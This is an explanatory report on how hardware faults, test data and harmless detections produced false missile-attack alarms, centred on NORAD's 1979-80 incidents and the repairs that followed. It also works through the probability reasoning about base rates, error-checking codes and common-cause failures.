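# Hardware faults mistaken for attacks in automated warning and defence systems

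## How a warning system turns sensor readings into an alarm

Missile warning systems are networks of sensors, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and give a government minutes' notice of an attack. Air-defence systems do similar work against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, and other networks detect nuclear explosions. In all of these systems, someone has to decide what a reading means long before anyone can go and look. Sometimes a failed chip, a broken line or a faulty detector produces the reading, and the system reports an attack that isn't happening.

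The best-documented cases date from 1979 and 1980, when computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian headquarters for missile warning, several times generated false reports of Soviet missiles. Much of the declassified record appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of government memos with commentary. According to the collection, satellites of that period gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from the Soviet Union, the older northern radars gave about 15, and the radars facing the oceans gave three to seven minutes' warning of a missile from a nearby submarine.

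This report distinguishes three terms that are often used interchangeably. A *fault* is a defect or malfunction in hardware, whether permanent, intermittent or momentary. An *artefact* is a pattern in the data that comes from the instrument and not from the thing it observes. A *false alarm* is a report of an attack when there is none, whatever the cause. A satellite that is working properly can produce a false alarm when it detects a harmless rocket, and a fault can prevent an alarm during a real attack by blanking a screen.

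### From detection to protective action

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater described the American system to the Senate Armed Services Committee as having three segments: sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. The process can be divided further into six stages: sensing, processing, message, display, human assessment and protective action.

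Suppose a submarine fires a missile at the United States in 1980. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the burning motor shortly after launch. Within minutes, a Pave Paws radar, built to find submarine-launched missiles, tracks the missile itself. At this stage, a sensor can miss the missile, respond to something that resembles one, or generate a signal when nothing is there.

Processing turns the raw reading into a claim about an object. For the satellites, according to Hart and Goldwater, this means comparing the infrared signature with signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. The *threat classifier* is the part of the system that sorts objects into classes such as missile, aircraft or harmless object. In a *learned classifier*, the sorting rules are fitted to example data by a training procedure rather than written by hand. Both learned and hand-written classifiers can put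 a correct reading into the wrong class, and the computer running them can also fail. On 21 June 1978 a computer mistake in PARCS, a radar that picks up missiles late in their flight, set off a seven-minute emergency conference. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978), military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski that the attack had looked improbable from the start. PARCS came near the end of the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected a real attack first.

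The system then has to transmit the results. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, reported that NORAD's system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. One segment processed the warning data, another tracked everything in orbit and predicted where falling objects would land, and a communications segment formatted and routed the messages. GAO judged the communications segment the most critical because every message passed through it. A failure there can drop a true warning or put a false one into a properly formed message.

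The routes also differed by sensor. Data from the satellites and Pave Paws went directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate. Those posts could therefore compare two versions of the submarine threat, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD. Data from every other warning sensor went only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts. An error in NORAD's computers could therefore reach those posts without any raw data from those sensors to check it against.

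The display reduces all of this to a count of missiles and perhaps a map. The count doesn't show how the system arrived at it, and the way the system presents it can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. When the Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced a siren and a large red screen flashing a launch warning. The system gave its report the highest level of confidence. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that such alerts get an operator's attention but can also worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence.

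In the American system, people assessed warning data by conference call. In the first call, a missile display conference, duty officers at the four posts evaluated the data until NORAD's commander judged whether they indicated a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the President, but nobody had convened one by October 1980.

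On these calls, NORAD reported both its confidence in the system and its assessment of the threat. Confidence can be high even when there is no threat. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled a PARCS track from a few weeks earlier that came with "high confidence". The track was accurate, but the object was a piece of space hardware falling out of orbit. Officers who are confident that the equipment works must still decide whether it has detected an attack, and they may have very little time to do so. In the same memo, Odom described listening to NORAD repeat its confidence during another alert and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

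Protective action often starts before the assessment ends. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers and had them start engines even on data it knew to be ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent and pointed out that many further steps, all under senior control, came between starting engines and flying an attack mission. The other side may still notice the preparations. According to the National Security Archive, reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether an American alert could provoke a Soviet one in a chain reaction, and the official who answered would not assure them that it couldn't.

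### Five causes of a false alarm

In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett groups a training exercise, a weather phenomenon and a malfunction as events that one state might misread as an attack by another. The grouping makes sense for estimating the risk of war, since the danger comes from the misreading. But catching the error requires separating the causes, because a check that exposes one may miss another.

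Many false alarms begin when working sensors detect something real but harmless, and the detection is hard to interpret. Phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce infrared signals similar to a missile's, and radars have picked up the moon and falling rocket bodies. A real missile can also mislead. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the early track of one was consistent with a range of impact points, which the military calls a threat fan. Odom (1980) reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

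A sensor artefact is a signal that corresponds to nothing outside the instrument, such as one from a detector element stuck at a bright value. Moving or reconfiguring a sensor can also produce odd data, so the American command posts routinely held a conference when operators did either.

A processing or communication fault occurs after the sensor takes its reading, so the final message can be wrong even when the reading is correct or entirely blank. In June 1980, a faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer put missile counts into messages while the sensors showed no missiles. Nobody can detect this kind of error from the final message alone, but someone with access to the sensor readings can spot it quickly.

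Test data and human error form a separate class because test data are designed to resemble an attack. On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack appeared on NORAD's live display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski an account in which Secretary of Defense Harold Brown conceded that the operations staff could not immediately identify the display as false. Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion and says that software being tested on NORAD's computers had passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact mode of failure could not be reproduced.

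Two smaller cases followed, both recorded in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, during a simulation at a Pave Paws site that was not yet in service, the computer treated one simulated target as real. On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia caused test data to go out as real. The Joint Chiefs' memo attributes the switch error to the operator in Australia, while an accompanying Pentagon memo attributes it to an operator at Buckley, another station in the network, who gave Australia the wrong order. Each event led to a missile display conference, but no forces reacted to either. A general was monitoring both tests, and all participants in the second had received 72 hours' notice, which largely explains how quickly they recognised the error.

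The remaining cause is hostile deception. An adversary might feed false signals to a sensor or false messages into a network, either to provoke a reaction or to wear down trust in the system. None of the alerts described here began this way. Deception belongs in a separate category because an adversary who knows the system's checks will try to produce something that passes them. A fault's output isn't designed to pass those checks, so it will often look wrong to a trained officer, as random numbers do.

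### The detection threshold

Every detector responds to some extent to things other than its target. Designers therefore set a *detection threshold*, a signal level below which the system discards readings. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect.

Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more missiles can sharply increase false detections. Suppose, as an invented example, that background readings are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that readings from real missiles have the same spread around 5. With the threshold at 4, the detector catches about 84% of missiles and lets through about 3 in 100,000 background readings. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches almost 98% of missiles but lets through about 135 in 100,000 background readings, roughly forty times as many. A better sensor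 reduces this trade-off by moving the two distributions further apart, but as long as they overlap, no threshold can eliminate both missed missiles and false detections.

Hart and Goldwater found this problem in the American system. They described a continuing difficulty in making it sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. Since a missed attack could be catastrophic and a false detection usually led only to a telephone call, the system favoured sensitivity.

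Astronomers running an alert network for exploding stars must also choose how low to set their alarm thresholds. *SNEWS* weighs the sensitivity gained from lower thresholds against wasted resources and lost credibility, and accepts an average of one false alert per century. The network can be strict because a missed supernova means only the loss of a rare observation. A missile warning system needs credibility just as much, but stricter thresholds could cause it to miss an attack. In his June 1980 memo to President Carter, Brown wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

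The threshold acts only on sensor readings. A chip that fails further down the chain inserts its error after that point, so even a very strict threshold does not make such hardware errors less frequent.

### How often the American system raised an alarm

The system's sensitivity led to many conferences. Hart and Goldwater report 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and another 78 to evaluate detections that possibly threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, the figures were 2,159 and 69. Routine conferences thus rose from about four a day to twelve, while conferences on possible threats rose from about one every five days to one every two or three.

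All 3,703 routine conferences took place either because a sensor had detected something or because the sensors' configuration had changed. The totals do not separate these causes, so it is impossible to tell from them how many conferences resulted from harmless outside events and how many from the instruments.

Computers and communications equipment also produced errors. Spokesmen for NORAD, which ran the equipment, thought it might transmit false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. The only rate that bears directly on hardware faults outside the sensors is therefore a guess.

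Only four cases in 1979 and 1980 reached a threat assessment conference:

| Date | What set it off | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | The Mount Hebo radar picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit | Real but harmless object |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live computer system | Test data |
| 15 March 1980 | One of four Soviet training launches had an unusual threat fan | Real but harmless launch |
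| 3 June 1980 | A bad chip in a communications computer | Communication fault |

GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, when the same chip problem recurred, but four is the better count. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts the response below that level, and the Department of Defense memo records only a missile display conference.

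The number was not unusual, either. The PARCS error of June 1978 caused the third such call in the first half of that year. The mix of causes does stand out, because sensor pickups and reconfigurations account for all the routine conferences, yet two of the four serious cases began inside the computer system. A plausible reason is that data entering late in the chain bypass the sorting that removes most harmless detections. Four cases are too few to establish that, and one caused less alarm than its place among the serious cases suggests, because on 3 June the duty officer called the conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

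### How much a single alarm proves

How much an alarm should raise an officer's belief that an attack is under way depends on both the quality of the sensor and how often attacks happen. The *base rate* is the frequency of real attacks in the period or set of cases considered, before taking any alarm into account. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the American and Russian systems with fault trees, which trace how separate failures combine into a larger one, and Poisson processes, which treat events as arriving independently at an average rate.

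Assume that the probability of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 1,100 years. Assume that the sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks, and that in an hour without an attack it raises a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or about once in fourteen months. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the first of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

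P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.001

So the probability that an alarm from this sensor signals a real attack is about 0.1%. In a billion hours, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and about 100,000 false alarms. An officer who hears one of these roughly 100,100 alarms cannot tell from the sound alone whether it is one of the 99 real ones.

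The alarm is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900, but an attack was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely after the alarm. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would leave the probability that an alarm means an attack at about 0.1%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 1%. For that probability to reach 50%, the sensor could raise only about one false alarm in 1,100 years.

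NORAD guessed that it had two or three equipment errors a year. If each error counted as an alarm, the probability that an alarm meant a real attack would be between 0.03% and 0.04%, even if the sensors never responded to anything harmless. This is a good reason to want confirmation from a second, different kind of sensor before anyone believes the first.

The base rate can also change within days. Suppose that in a grave crisis the probability of attack rises to 1 in 10,000 per hour. The same alarm from the same sensor then has about a 50% probability of being real. An officer who takes the crisis into account is reasoning correctly, but a chip can fail as easily in a crisis as in a quiet week, and its false report will be far more believable in a crisis. The National Security Archive summarises a related criticism of official confidence in the system by the political scientist Scott Sagan,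 who argues that if the false alerts of 1979–80 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done worse.

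## The 1980 chip failure that reported Soviet missiles

NORAD's computers sent out false reports of Soviet missiles three times in ten days in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. NORAD's spokesmen expected about that many equipment errors in a year. Several officials wrote accounts of these alerts within weeks. Together, the accounts show fairly exactly what the officers saw, how they responded and where the reported missile numbers came from.

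### Three alerts in ten days

The alert of 28 May lasted six seconds. According to the Department of Defense memo that Harold Brown sent to President Carter on 7 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the older northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). At nearly the same moment, the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

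The alert of 3 June lasted just over half an hour. Hart and Goldwater put its start at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time. A NORAD talking paper from July 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*, puts the first false attack report at SAC a minute earlier. It also records that Pentagon displays had shown a few missiles, marked as non-threatening, four minutes before that. The intervals between events are more consistent across the accounts than the clock times, so it is easiest to count from SAC's first false display.

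At minute 0, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number rose eighteen seconds later and soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. At minute 2, SAC's duty controller sounded the klaxon that sends the alert crews to their bombers and tankers, and the crews started their engines. NORAD gave an all-clear by voice a minute later. SAC's screen went blank, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft.

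The numbers reappeared at minute 6, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based intercontinental missiles. At minute 12, the Pentagon's display showed a threat for the first time: 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference at minute 14, and shortly afterwards his display changed to 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already hit their targets. NORAD judged the information false at minute 15, but the duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference at minute 24.

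Two flying command posts also reacted. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on to the Pentagon, the national airborne command post, from which a president could direct a war, taxied into take-off position at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's consoles, and the senior watch officer ordered the aircraft to stay where it was. Pacific Command's aircraft, Blue Eagle, took off at minute 26. Two minutes later, Atlantic Command wrongly reported submarine missiles. NORAD issued its formal "no" at minute 29, the conference ended at minute 32, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

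The accounts disagree about when Blue Eagle took off. Hart and Goldwater say it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while NORAD's chronology puts the take-off three minutes before the formal assessment, though well after NORAD had first called the data false. Brown told Carter that the aircraft launched because a threat assessment conference had opened. This is the most likely explanation, since such conferences are held partly to start measures of this kind. The National Security Archive still calls the reasons for the launch mysterious, and adds that the aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

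The alert of 6 June began in the afternoon, when SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and the alternate post's showed 2,020. SAC sounded its klaxon at minute 2, and its crews again started their engines. The Pentagon also opened a missile display conference at minute 2. NORAD rejected the displays 90 seconds later, and the conference closed at minute 4. False numbers kept appearing until minute 14, and SAC ended its alert at minute 17. No SAC aircraft taxied or took off on either day.

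| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate command post | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles | Nothing | 9,000 missiles | Nothing |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine-launched; later 2,020 intercontinental | 200 submarine-launched, then 220 intercontinental | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 June | 2,000 intercontinental | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles | Nothing |

The accounts differ on some of the entries. For 3 June, the fact sheet mentions only submarine-launched missiles, whereas Brown's memo and the Senate report add intercontinental ones. For 6 June, Brown did not state the type of the six missiles reported at the Pentagon, but Hart and Goldwater describe them as intercontinental. The two-minute conference that afternoon is also hard to reconcile with GAO's listing of 6 June as a threat assessment conference.

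### How a line test became an attack report

In an attack, NORAD would have had only minutes to warn the other command posts, so it needed to know at every moment that its lines to them were working. To test the lines, its computers continuously sent filler messages to SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate post and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. These messages had the same format as a real attack report and differed only in having zeros for the number of missiles.

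A minicomputer called a multiplexer assembled the messages by putting results from NORAD's main computers into a form suitable for transmission. NORAD's system had two channels, each with its own multiplexer, and the one on channel B, which was in use at the time, had a failing 74175 chip. Hart and Goldwater report that the failure replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and that it was random which command post received a bad message and which part of the message contained the 2s.

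The 74175 is a standard logic chip that stores four binary digits. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns one into the other. This may be why 2s appeared so often, although neither Brown nor the senators trace the error that far. But displays at the alternate post showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May, and those at the Pentagon showed 6 on 6 June. Neither number contains a 2, and both 9 (1001) and 6 (0110) differ from 0 by two bits. Brown's statement that random 2s caused all three events therefore doesn't account for all of the figures in his own memo. GAO says more loosely that the faulty component wrote numbers into blank spaces, which fits every display but explains less.

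NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, so they stayed clear throughout and correctly showed what its sensors had detected. But NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else. When SAC telephoned on 3 June to ask about the missiles, its screens showed them and NORAD's did not, though both staffs were reading their screens correctly.

### Three clues that the data were false

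Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They concluded this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things.

The best evidence of a false alarm was that the sensors had detected no launches. At SAC and the Pentagon, direct readings from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars appeared on the same boards as the output from NORAD's computers. If submarines had fired 200 missiles, the officers would have seen them in the direct readings too. The 2,020 intercontinental missiles were a little harder to rule out, because data from the northern BMEWS radars went only to NORAD. Even so, the satellites should have detected those launches several minutes before BMEWS could.

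The sequence of numbers was also implausible. Hundreds of reported missiles appeared, vanished and came back as a different type. Even without radar, people in the Pentagon could doubt a report that 220 missiles had already landed.

The command posts disagreed partly by luck, because the chip's errors varied from message to message. If the chip had put the same false number into every message, the three outside posts would have agreed with one another, and only NORAD's blank screens and the direct sensor data would have contradicted them.

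In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter on 13 June that the people responsible had recognised the error within two or three minutes. This fits NORAD's all-clear at minute 3 of the first June alert. But the alert took another half an hour to end, during which the Pentagon raised the level of the conference and Pacific Command launched an aircraft. Critics have disputed Brown's conclusion that human safeguards were enough. At a minimum, people can know that a display is wrong without having a procedure that lets everyone act on that knowledge.

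### Why the first repair failed

After 3 June, NORAD installed a "software trap" (the term used in its talking paper), a program change meant to detect the error if it recurred and interrupt the transmission. NORAD also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping that the error would recur so that engineers could find its source. The error recurred on lines still connected to the bomber force. The trap did not detect it quickly enough, and SAC's crews ran to their aircraft again.

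Brown told Carter that the trap had failed but gave no technical reason. The trap was designed to look for a known error, and it may have missed this one because the chip's output kept changing and had no recognisable pattern. SAC's first false count was 2 on 3 June and 2,000 on 6 June. The trap may also have run in the main computer, where it would have checked messages before the minicomputer corrupted them and found nothing wrong. GAO later concluded that NORAD had too few software checks on outgoing messages, which is consistent with both explanations.

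A second precaution was already in place. Voice Tell, a secure telephone line between NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, stayed open so that officers could override a false computer report at once. It may have helped keep the 6 June conference short. The bomber crews still left their barracks, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack, however doubtful.

### How certain was the diagnosis?

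Hart and Goldwater describe the events of 6 June as a successful reproduction of the error. The National Security Archive contrasts this with a memo of 12 July, in which Brown told Carter that NORAD's tests had not made the suspect chip malfunction again. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

The two statements can both be true. On 6 June the complete system was running in its live configuration, while the tests Brown mentioned concerned the suspected circuit. An intermittent fault may depend on temperature, voltage or timing, and a test bench may not recreate the combination that triggers it. The fault might also have returned on 6 June without the attempt to provoke it.

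Investigators examined the silver tarnish on the chip's pins as a possible cause of the intermittent fault. Texas Instruments, the chemistry laboratory at the Air Force Academy, a private laboratory in Colorado and the contractor Ford Aerospace each concluded that tarnish had played no part. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, still identified the chip, a 74175, as the cause. The evidence that the fault lay in the minicomputer is stronger than the evidence that it lay in this chip. All three alerts happened in the same computer configuration, the false numbers arrived only on lines that the minicomputer supplied, and NORAD's own displays, which bypassed it, never showed them. No evidence that direct singles out the chip among the minicomputer's parts, and some doubt remains because no one could make the chip fail again.

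Engineers also found defects in the equipment around the 46-cent chip, though nobody blamed them for the alerts. An audit of more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires revealed wiring errors and mistakes in the documents that described the wiring. Another team had to rewire the power distribution for part of the communications system.

### The repairs

As an immediate remedy, NORAD bypassed the minicomputer by switching to its backup computer, which used entirely different hardware and software. With the backup, all the command posts received the same information, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. The US Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), an update that Brown sent Carter in August, confirms that the main system was no longer the primary source of warning data for the other command centres.

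A more basic repair was to change the filler message, which had looked like an attack report with missile counts of zero. NORAD replaced it with an ordinary communications test that contained no missile counts, so a wrong digit could no longer turn it into a report of an attack. NORAD also put monitors on the critical lines to sound an alarm in its command post whenever a message with missile counts went out.

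NORAD's staff got a display of everything their computers were sending to the other posts, and its commander took over the release of all outgoing warnings. New software traced each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input. These measures dealt with NORAD's inability to see what it was transmitting. Waiting for the commander's approval delays real warnings, but it also gives him a chance to stop false ones.

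SAC changed its rules as well. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. According to NORAD's talking paper, any change in SAC's posture depended on both NORAD's confidence in its system and direct satellite or radar data. Had this rule been in force in early June, the crews would probably have stayed in their barracks. As late as 13 June, Brown had defended the older practice, arguing that bombers no longer flew round the clock and so had to prepare for take-off on any indication. The new rule delayed those preparations by some seconds to reduce the number of false alerts.

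According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report of 14 June, the Joint Chiefs' director of operations sent the commands a message on 12 June clarifying the procedures. A conference call followed the next day to make sure everyone had understood the message.

### What an error-checking code can catch

One of the technical repairs was a *cyclic redundancy check*, which NORAD developed with the consultants Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The sender computes a short code from the message's digits and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the computation on the digits that arrive. If the two codes differ, something changed in transit, and the receiver can discard the message.

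In a simplified version of the check, the code is the remainder after dividing the missile count by 97. For a count of 000, the remainder is 0, so the sender transmits "000, code 0". If a faulty chip then changes the count to 200, the receiver divides 200 by 97, gets a remainder of 6 and rejects the message because the attached code is 0. A real cyclic check works similarly, but it treats the whole message as a string of binary digits and divides it by a fixed pattern of bits, using arithmetic without carrying.

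The length of the code determines how often an error goes undetected. A 16-bit code has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a randomly scrambled message will match its code by accident about once in 65,536 times. A system that sends one scrambled message every second would miss an error about every 18 hours. Over half an hour, roughly the length of the alert of 3 June, the chance of missing at least one would be about 2.7%. Small errors are less likely to go undetected than random scrambling, because a standard 16-bit cyclic check catches every change to a single bit and every burst of errors up to 16 bits long.

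These figures assume that the sender computes the code before the error occurs. Suppose instead that the chip changes 000 to 200 before the equipment computes the code. The message goes out as "200, code 6". The receiver divides 200 by 97, gets a remainder of 6 and accepts the message. It would also accept every other false count the chip produced, because each would carry a correct code for the wrong number. Lengthening the code from 16 to 32 bits wouldn't catch any of these errors.

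A check that covered only the telephone line would not have caught the June fault, because the line delivered exactly what the minicomputer gave it. The main computer had to generate the code before the message reached the multiplexer, and the receiving command post had to verify it. Engineers call this an *end-to-end* check. Hart and Goldwater describe NORAD's new code as a powerful extension of end-to-end checking. The software that traced messages through their preparation served the same purpose inside NORAD.

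An end-to-end check can't detect a mistake made before it begins. If the main computer produces a wrong count without signalling an error, a kind of failure that also occurs in modern processors, the code will match the wrong count and the check at the destination will pass.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

The false alert of 9 November 1979 had begun before that point. That day, a simulated attack leaked from a software test into NORAD's warning computers as if it were real data. From there it went to SAC and the Pentagon and appeared on all their screens at the same time.

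The simulated attack lacked two of the three clues that had exposed the chip failure in June 1980. The command posts agreed with one another, and the numbers made sense because the simulation was designed to resemble a Soviet attack. Only the sensors contradicted the display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) stresses that the display had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, and did not look like a local glitch.

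The reaction went further than in June. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the national airborne command post took off without the President or the Secretary of Defense. The National Security Archive's 2020 posting on the incident reports that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with what NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart in December 1979. They said officials had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Hart had come to find out what had gone wrong, so the briefers had a reason to present the episode as under control. Brown's admission that the operations staff could not immediately tell that the display was false also casts doubt on their account.

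Most of the repairs of 1980 would have done little against such an event. A cyclic check would not have flagged the simulated data, since nothing corrupted them in transit. The new filler format would have made no difference, because the simulation produced actual attack reports. NORAD's new display of outgoing messages would have shown the same missiles as its other screens. SAC's rule of comparing NORAD's report with direct sensor data would have helped, as would keeping test data off the live computers.

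Before the accident, NORAD had recognised the danger of testing software on its live system and asked for a separate computer, but it didn't get one for lack of funds. It eventually built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million, with computers equivalent to those in its headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain. The centre began work in September 1980. GAO concluded that this kind of false alert should not recur, since programmers no longer tested software on the live system.

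### False reports after the repairs

The repairs did not end false reports. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a summary of testimony from September of that year, says that NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier alerts but that "the false events have not stopped". The summary doesn't give the number of false events or their causes, so we can't tell from it whether the repairs had failed or other parts had begun to break. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command systems whom the National Security Archive cites, also wrote that failures continued after 1980, but without setting off alert measures. If so, the newer procedures may have kept faults in the newer equipment from triggering those measures.

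GAO also found that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically. In June 1980, officers had treated disagreement between displays as a sign that something was broken. But if displays can disagree because their computers work differently, disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault and might also appear during a real attack. Replacement equipment would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest.

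On the evening of 26 June 2026, the emergency warning system of the United Arab Emirates sent the public a false missile alert. The National Emergency, Crisis and Disasters Management Authority blamed a technical malfunction, according to *False missile alert* (Emirates 24/7, 2026). The authority apologised, said its teams had started work as soon as they detected the problem, and asked residents to rely on official sources.

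It did not identify the component that had malfunctioned, or say whether the fault lay in hardware, software or how someone had used them. It also did not explain whether any sensor had reported a missile, how the teams noticed the mistake or what they changed afterwards. A failed chip, a stray test message and a mistaken detection could all be called a "technical malfunction", but each would need a different repair. Distinguishing between these causes in the American case required the internal memos and a Senate investigation.

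## When a dead line or a lost satellite is taken for an attack

The faults of 1979 and 1980 made screens show missiles that didn't exist. A fault can also stop messages from arriving, which officers may find just as alarming, because anyone planning a surprise nuclear attack would want to destroy the warning radars and cut the lines to the command posts first. A dead line at headquarters could therefore be the first sign of an attack or of an ordinary equipment failure. Air-defence crews face a similar problem when an aircraft doesn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that a friendly transponder should answer.

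### How strongly silence points to an attack

A ratio of two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(silence | attack) ÷ P(silence | fault, no attack)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the lines go silent during an attack, divided by the chance that a fault silences them in the same period when nobody is attacking. The odds of an attack after the lines go silent equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

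This example assumes the earlier illustrative base rate of one attack in 10 million hours and a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one line fails in a given hour. It also assumes that an attack would silence a particular line half the time, and all three lines to a radar 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the chance that silent lines mean an attack depends on how the lines are routed.

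| What goes silent | Chance in an attack | Chance from a fault | Ratio | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.005% |
| Three independent lines | 40% | 1 in a billion | 400 million | 98% |
| Three lines through one relay station | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.04% |

Three independent lines almost never fail by chance in the same hour, so losing all three would be close to proof of an attack. But if they all pass through a relay station that fails once in 10,000 hours, losing them together is very weak evidence. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. An officer who doesn't know about the relay station would put the probability of an attack at 98% when it is 0.04%.

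In a grave crisis, with the probability of attack at 1 in 10,000 per hour, even an officer who knew about the relay station would put the chance that an attack was under way at about 29%.

### The relay station in Colorado, 1961

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and with its early-warning radar sites at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be redundant and independent, so the staff saw only two explanations, an extraordinary coincidence or a coordinated attack. They ordered all ready bombers to prepare for take-off. Aircraft already in the air then reported no sign of an attack. Investigators later traced the outage to a single relay station in Colorado.

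The staff reasoned soundly from a mistaken understanding of the network. Crews who could see the radar site for themselves resolved the question by reporting over a different channel. If crews would see an intact site from the air in only 1 in 100 attacks, seeing one would divide the odds of an attack by about 100.

The evidence for this episode is much weaker than for the alerts of 1980 and comes mainly from accounts written decades later. Some of them list Fylingdales in England among the silent radar sites, although it didn't enter service until 1963. The accounts agree on the shared relay station, which is the most credible part of the story, but details such as the exact sites and the state of the bombers are less certain.

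### The bomb detectors and the blackout of 1965

The United States was already building a system to resolve this kind of doubt. Western Union designed the Bomb Alarm System in 1959, and it was in full operation by 1962. Its optical sensors stood near American cities and military bases and at early-warning radar sites abroad. Each sensor was designed to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and report it by telephone or telegraph line before the blast arrived, and to ignore lightning, sunlight and electrical surges.

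At the command posts, each sensor showed green when it was working, yellow when it had failed or lost contact, and red when it had detected a flash. A bombed site would turn red before it went silent, while a broken line would only turn yellow. An attack was therefore much less likely to produce silence without a red signal first, which lowered the numerator of the ratio.

On 9 November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. The sensors in the area should have turned yellow, but circuit errors turned some of them, near different cities, red. An attack could have caused both the blackout and the red signals, so the command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert.

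The armed forces apparently did not go on alert. This story too rests on later accounts, which disagree on whether two sensors or several showed red and do not explain the circuit errors. It is therefore unclear whether the power failure caused the errors or only exposed existing faults. Either way, officers could not treat the red lights and the blackout as independent pieces of evidence.

### Satellites that suddenly go blind

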